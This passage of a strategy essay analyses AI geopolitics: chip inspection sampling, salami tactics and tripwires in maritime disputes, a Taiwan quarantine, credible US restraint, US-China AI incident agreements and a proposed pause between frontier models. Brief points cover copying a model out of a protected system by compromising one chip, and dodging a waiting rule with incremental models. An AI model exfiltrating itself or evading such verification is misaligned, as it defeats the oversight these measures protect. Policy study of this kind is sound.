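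Inspectors could also examine one in every thousand finished chips in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance of examining at least one. With 3,000 the chance rises to 95 percent, but with a single chip it is only 0.1 percent. Sampling could therefore catch a country preparing a large secret training run, but it would be nearly useless against a thief who, as Aarne and Petrie point out, might need to compromise only one chip to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

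Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they don't expect this to defeat the system, because the most powerful models need far more. This may be their weakest assumption. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that a modest amount of further training could give an existing model a dangerous ability, in which case a small hidden data center might be enough.

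If better verification cut detection from three months to two weeks, the rival could respond in three and a half months, just inside the four-month breakout. The processors would have to be in place before the forbidden research began, since nobody could refit a country's stock of chips in the weeks after an alarm. Arnold also worries that the AI-assisted verification Hendrycks and colleagues hope for may not be ready until after AI has passed the point where a rival would have needed it.

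## How defenders hold a line and rivals agree on limits

Inspections need a rival's consent, but a defender can take other measures alone. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass reverses his five conditions to get five countermeasures. A defender can find easier ways to retaliate, such as sanctions, cyber operations or a small fait accompli elsewhere. It can make steps easier to reverse by spotting them early and delaying the intruder. It can openly fortify the disputed place, so that a step is harder from the start. It can watch for a series of steps and keep its public united on resisting one. And it can signal clearly that one success won't open the way to others.

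In Maass's game, a defender that would accept a step can decide to retaliate instead if retaliating loses it less. In the earlier example, the step took 2 units of influence and the defender feared losing 8 more. Retaliating would lose it 4 and had a 0.3 chance of working, so it expected to save only 3 and accepted the step. If new sanctions let it retaliate while losing only 2, it would do so. It would also retaliate if better surveillance and a local garrison raised the chance of reversal to 0.5, because it would then expect to save 5, more than the 4 it would lose.

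An intruder that expects retaliation may still go ahead, but a defender can deter it with a smaller punishment if the step is more likely to be reversed. Suppose the intruder gives up 1 to take a step that would be worth 10 if it succeeded, counting later gains. With a 0.3 chance of reversal, it expects to keep 7, a net gain of 6, so only a punishment above 6 would deter it. With a 0.7 chance, it expects to keep 3, a net gain of 2, so a punishment just above 2 is enough.

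Maass prefers denial and varied punishments to threats of war because those threats depend on a leader's later willingness to fight over something minor. After Russia seized Crimea, President Obama said "We don't need a war" and chose sanctions. Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, estimated by the end of 2015 that they had cost the country more than $100 billion, but Russia kept Crimea. Maass would rather make intrusions harder in advance, as NATO did in 2016 when it decided to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. He admits this is difficult because intruders tend to choose peripheral places where defenders don't want to spend the money.

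### Soldiers as a tripwire

A tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack, placed where an attacker must fight it to advance. This leaves the attacker, rather than the defender, to decide whether to fire first. The Western garrisons in West Berlin could not have beaten the Soviet army, but killing their soldiers would probably have brought their governments into a war.

Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis and cites West Berlin as the precedent. Japan controls the Senkakus, which China claims, but has no troops on them, and he considers this a serious vulnerability. By his count, no third party had fired a shot to defend the victim of an island grab in the previous century, so Japan would be unwise to assume that another country would retake an empty island for it.

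But Altman also warns that placing a tripwire can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli. If Japan landed soldiers on the Senkakus, China would have to accept them or risk a fight to remove them. He thinks Japan has less and less opportunity to do this gradually as China grows stronger. The choice of troops also matters, since an ally's soldiers may not deter the intruder, and American soldiers may not be worth the risk.

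Maass has less confidence in tripwires. He wants deployments that improve local defenses, and he considers Spanish Florida a better guide than Berlin to China's maritime disputes. That seems right for most reefs. The United States was prepared to risk a great deal for Berlin, but a platoon on a reef deters an attack only if its government would go to war over the platoon.

Tripwires also work poorly against uncrewed incursions. A drone can pass a garrison without attacking it, as a Chinese drone did at Pratas. The defender could block the way with its own uncrewed boats, but the shootdown experiments suggest that losing them would cause little anger, so they would make a weak tripwire. Crewed boats would be a stronger deterrent because their crews would be in danger.

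### Four answers to one boat

If an autonomous patrol boat enters waters that a defender controls, the defender could jam it, publish a rule for sinking the next one, penalize the companies that built it, or take a step of its own elsewhere.

Jamming injures nobody directly and can stop as soon as the boat leaves, but it shows the intruder which signals the defender can block and may disrupt other ships nearby. It works best on a remotely controlled boat. An autonomous boat may keep going without its radio link, and if it can't determine its position, it could enter the harbor it was programmed to avoid. The defender might then mistake the result of its own jamming for an attack.

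A defender can easily announce that it will sink any uncrewed vessel that ignores three warnings. The Strategist's *The West needs to draw the line on Russian, Chinese grey-zone provocations* (2025) calls for clear lines like this, arguing that Russia and China will otherwise go on drawing them for the West. But with a clear rule, the intruder knows how far it can go and chooses when the defender has to enforce it. David Sacks (2026), who studies Asia at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Paint it black* that China already believes it knows exactly where the American and Taiwanese lines are, and acts as it pleases right up to them. He would rather make China unsure where they are. One advantage of a rule that covers only uncrewed vessels is that the defender can enforce it without killing anyone.

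Economic penalties let a defender respond without a confrontation at sea. Sacks suggests that if Chinese forces entered Taiwan's territorial waters, the United States could restrict exports to any company that helped build their ships or aircraft. That could include the company that wrote the patrol boat's software. American exporters would lose sales, and government departments would have to coordinate in ways they might resist. The risk is economic retaliation, such as the rare-earth controls that followed the Affiliates Rule in 2025.

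A defender that answers with a matching step elsewhere can choose a place where it is stronger. Sacks would answer especially serious Chinese pressure by sending more Typhon missile launchers to the region or holding more exercises in Japan's southwestern islands. In Altman's example, China seizes only the largest of the Senkaku Islands and Japan responds by occupying the smaller ones. Such steps may require an ally's consent and bring more forces within range of each other. A defender could send drones instead, but Valencia warns in *South China Sea* that drones are tempting to capture or destroy because they may lack sovereign immunity, the legal protection warships have from seizure.

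### Whether to answer pressure in kind

The Philippines has mostly answered Chinese pressure with publicity. Its coast guard releases videos and reports of Chinese ships ramming Philippine vessels or firing water cannons at them. Misalucha-Willoughby (2026), in *Transparency Alone Won't Deter China in the South China Sea*, says Filipinos generally approve but publicity is not a strategy on its own. She notes that the Philippines recently counted 101 Chinese navy and coast guard ships around four disputed features, up from 56 in August 2026. This is weak evidence that publicity failed, because China might have sent even more ships without it. HCSS's *Grey Zone Activities against Taiwan at Sea* (2026) still recommends timely evidence and access for independent journalists as part of a routine response.

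Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Needs Its Own Grey-Zone Tactics in the South China Sea* proposes a more forceful approach. It adapts the American military's targeting cycle, replacing the strike with a response that does not physically damage anything expensive or crewed. When Chinese ships launch drones to harass or watch a partner's vessels, allied forces would jam the drones or bring them down on the spot. They might also act against Chinese drones elsewhere as a diversion, while warning China of further consequences if its ships did not break off.

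The shootdown experiments give some support to starting with drones. But the proposal also recommends the same tools, as more potent, against larger ships and aircraft, which usually have people on board. Jamming a crewed ship's navigation in crowded waters could cause a collision, and the evidence about uncrewed drones would not apply.

Another proposal, The Strategist's *Strike missiles and cheap drones*, favors denial, with Southeast Asian countries buying drones and mobile missile launchers that can fire and quickly move, so that China would hesitate to project power over them. These weapons might deter an attack but are of little use against harassment with water cannons. Sacks makes the same criticism of American policy on Taiwan, arguing that weapons meant to defeat an invasion do little about daily incursions.

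Sacks acknowledges two risks in responding more strongly. Taiwan might provoke China to get more American help, so he wants Washington to decide case by case instead of promising a response. China might also answer with still more pressure. He accepts this second risk because he thinks inaction teaches Beijing that coercion works. The record since he wrote is mixed, with fewer Chinese flights around Taiwan but more coast guard activity.

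China would probably not see an in-kind response as merely restoring the balance. *No bullying the small, no blackmail by the small*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run Global Times, presents China's actions as answers to Philippine provocations and warns that "restraint is not unlimited". Each side could therefore jam the other's drones while believing it was the one responding. The case for answering in kind is strongest when the target is a machine, the effect is temporary and the defender says in advance what would end the response.

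### Preparing for a quarantine

Eyck Freymann, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong crisis over Taiwan. In *Defending Taiwan* (2026), he argues that a quarantine is more dangerous than an invasion. In a quarantine, China would take control of Taiwan's trade in the name of customs enforcement.

Freymann's *The Real Threat to Taiwan* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which Chinese authorities demand the manifests of flights to and from Taiwan. Nearly all airlines and shipping companies obey, because insurers would not cover them if they refused. Soon almost every ship and plane has to stop in China's Fujian province on the way. In September 2026 Freymann told a symposium in Taipei that the Chinese coast guard's radio questioning of merchant ships could grow into a "legal encirclement" of this kind, according to ANI's *China’s grey zone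 pressure on Taiwan could trigger crisis, Stanford scholar warns*.

Economic threats are a weak answer to a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan because the quarantine might cause little disruption at first, so Washington would have to start the financial crisis itself by imposing sanctions. Freymann wants the government to prepare to insure ships, resupply Taiwan and publish intelligence about Chinese plans. He would also reduce dependence on Chinese goods through tariffs or quotas that tighten on a predictable schedule, starting with drone parts.

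Of these measures, insurance looks the most useful. If insured ships kept sailing to Taiwan, China would have to stop them by force or let the quarantine fail, much as the Soviets had to choose whether to shoot down the planes supplying Berlin. Insurance would work only if crews were willing to make the trip.

Freymann also proposes "structured ambiguity", in which the United States would keep its One China policy but say it would answer coercion with a proportionate change of its own, to restore stability. A Chinese planner could reasonably take this as a promise of American faits accomplis. In The Wire China's *Eyck Freymann on Defending Taiwan* (2026), he says he doesn't think Xi will risk his wider program of "national rejuvenation" for Taiwan alone. But he concedes in *Defending Taiwan* that nobody knows how much risk Xi would accept.

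Other writers question how much Taiwan matters to the United States. China Books Review quotes Jennifer Kavanagh and Stephen Wertheim, who want the United States to help Taiwan from a distance and keep its own position in Asia however a conflict ends. It also quotes Michael Swaine, who calls Taiwan "important but not vital". If they are right, China would have good reason to doubt an American promise to break a quarantine.

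Although most of Freymann's plan doesn't concern AI, he wants the United States to do everything possible to keep its lead in AI and to develop a way of signaling its AI capabilities so that China doesn't misjudge them. An accurate signal could still alarm China if it confirmed that the US lead was growing.

### Making restraint believable

According to Patell and Guest, the credibility of an American promise not to threaten rivals' survival with AI depends on when the United States bears a loss from the promise and whether keeping the promise avoids that loss.

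Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained American government. An aggressive one gains the same 10, plus 50 from dominating its rivals later. If the United States tried to prove its good intentions by giving up 12 in some visible gesture, only the aggressive government would find the gesture worthwhile. A penalty above 50 that applied only if the United States tried to dominate its rivals would work better, because it would remove the aggressive government's motive without harming the restrained one.

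A public promise carries a penalty of this kind, because breaking it damages a country's reputation, but a dominant country might not care. Patell and Guest see more potential in collateral. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. However, AI-driven wealth could make that loss trivial, and a much stronger United States might take the chips back. Patell and Guest also think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

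A more ambitious commitment would make domination impossible. Engineers might design weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or AI models that refuse to help threaten other countries. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that no secret model existed. Even a model that always refused such requests could do general research that later led to a weapon.

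The promise can prevent a war even if it is imperfect. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring decisive dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get that dominance first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined danger is 12.5 percent. If China would attack at anything above 10 percent, a promise that lowered the last figure to 35 percent would prevent the attack, because the combined danger would fall below 9 percent.

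Modest measures might achieve a change of that size. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. They also suggest more oversight of secret programs that use AI to develop weapons, though new rules could alarm a rival if it took them as a sign that such weapons were close.

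### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr makes restraint one part of Resilient Equilibrium, his broader alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI progress abroad and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents, and would protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing and defending it.

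He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because peace then depended on making a first strike pointless. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

Critics would probably object that parts of the plan work against each other. Hidden, dispersed data centers are harder to attack, but they are also harder for a rival to monitor and look like preparations for a secret breakout. If China protected its AI industry the same way, the intelligence Mazarr wants would be harder to collect. Steady American investment meant to stay level may also look to China like an effort to pull ahead.

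Supporters of MAIM could add that a promise not to interfere protects a reckless developer as well as a careful one. Better hospitals and power grids would help a country survive many accidents, but probably not losing control of a superintelligence. Mazarr's plan is most convincing if progress stays gradual and the main dangers are separate attacks and accidents. In that case, resilience would be worth having even if China ignored the rest of the plan.

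### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, and that China's foreign ministry then announced a formal dialogue. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident reporting system to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which cites the Russian outlet RT. The two governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that month.

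The American and Chinese written accounts were almost identical. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the Americans wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "SI", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had spent little of their conversation on AI, and most of that on the change of name.

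Neither government said what counts as an incident or which agency would answer a call. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* interpret the term differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent's unauthorized access to a website could count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at the Australian Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

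Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Trump told reporters about "joint guardrails" and later said both countries wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). China's Xinhua news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only what Xi had told Trump the two countries should do.

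| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | In writing: next exchange "by November 2026" | In writing: next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September | In writing: for "SI incidents" | In writing: for "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails, November | Spoken: Trump's "joint guardrails" | Xi's call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |
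| Military decisions, November | Spoken: Bessent's account of an agreement | No written statement of an agreement |

Voice of America reported in November that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The two governments had put an earlier, narrower agreement in writing. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in 2024, the White House wrote that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

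Bessent also described the new agreement's scope in different ways. He spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The broadest version would forbid a missile defense that fires automatically, while the narrowest would allow an autonomous patrol boat to take one small step after another, because no single step would be a major operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

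Both governments continued to compete. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that was possible given the relationship.

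### A wait before the next model

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined his proposed legislation in November. It would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

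A fixed wait would slow development most when it was moving fastest. In the earlier example of a self-reinforcing acceleration, the first generation of AI took 12 months to develop and the tenth took about 1.6. A 90-day wait before each generation would lengthen the first by a quarter, to 15 months, and nearly triple the tenth, to 4.6 months. Every later generation would take at least three months.

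A foreign rival would find the wait hard to verify. It would need to know when the developer finished the model and whether anyone used it for research in the next 90 days, and satellite images would show neither. Evaluators inside the laboratory could inspect its records, but China would have to trust people working under American law or gain access for its own inspectors.

If China did learn of the model on the first day, the wait could give it enough time to respond. In the earlier timeline, the developer needed four months for its forbidden research, and its rival needed six months to respond. A 60-day wait would give the rival about six months in total, and a 90-day wait about seven. If the rival noticed nothing until the research began, the wait would give it no extra time.

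The words "much stronger" also leave room for salami tactics. A developer could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, and start using each for research immediately. A rule could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. The regulator would still need a more reliable measure of strength than a single benchmark score.

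Axios reported in December that David Sacks (the Trump adviser, not the Taiwan analyst) had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The charge fits the testing requirements better than the wait. A large company can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, while the wait would bind whichever company had just built the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call in September. Their support makes it less likely that the idea serves only Anthropic, but it could still benefit the leading companies as a group.

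Because the United States could lose ground by waiting, its willingness to wait might help persuade China that it was sincere. The same risk makes it hard for the United States to wait alone. If the American lead is only a few months, as Wildeford and Delaney think, Chinese developers that did not wait could erase much of it in 90 days.
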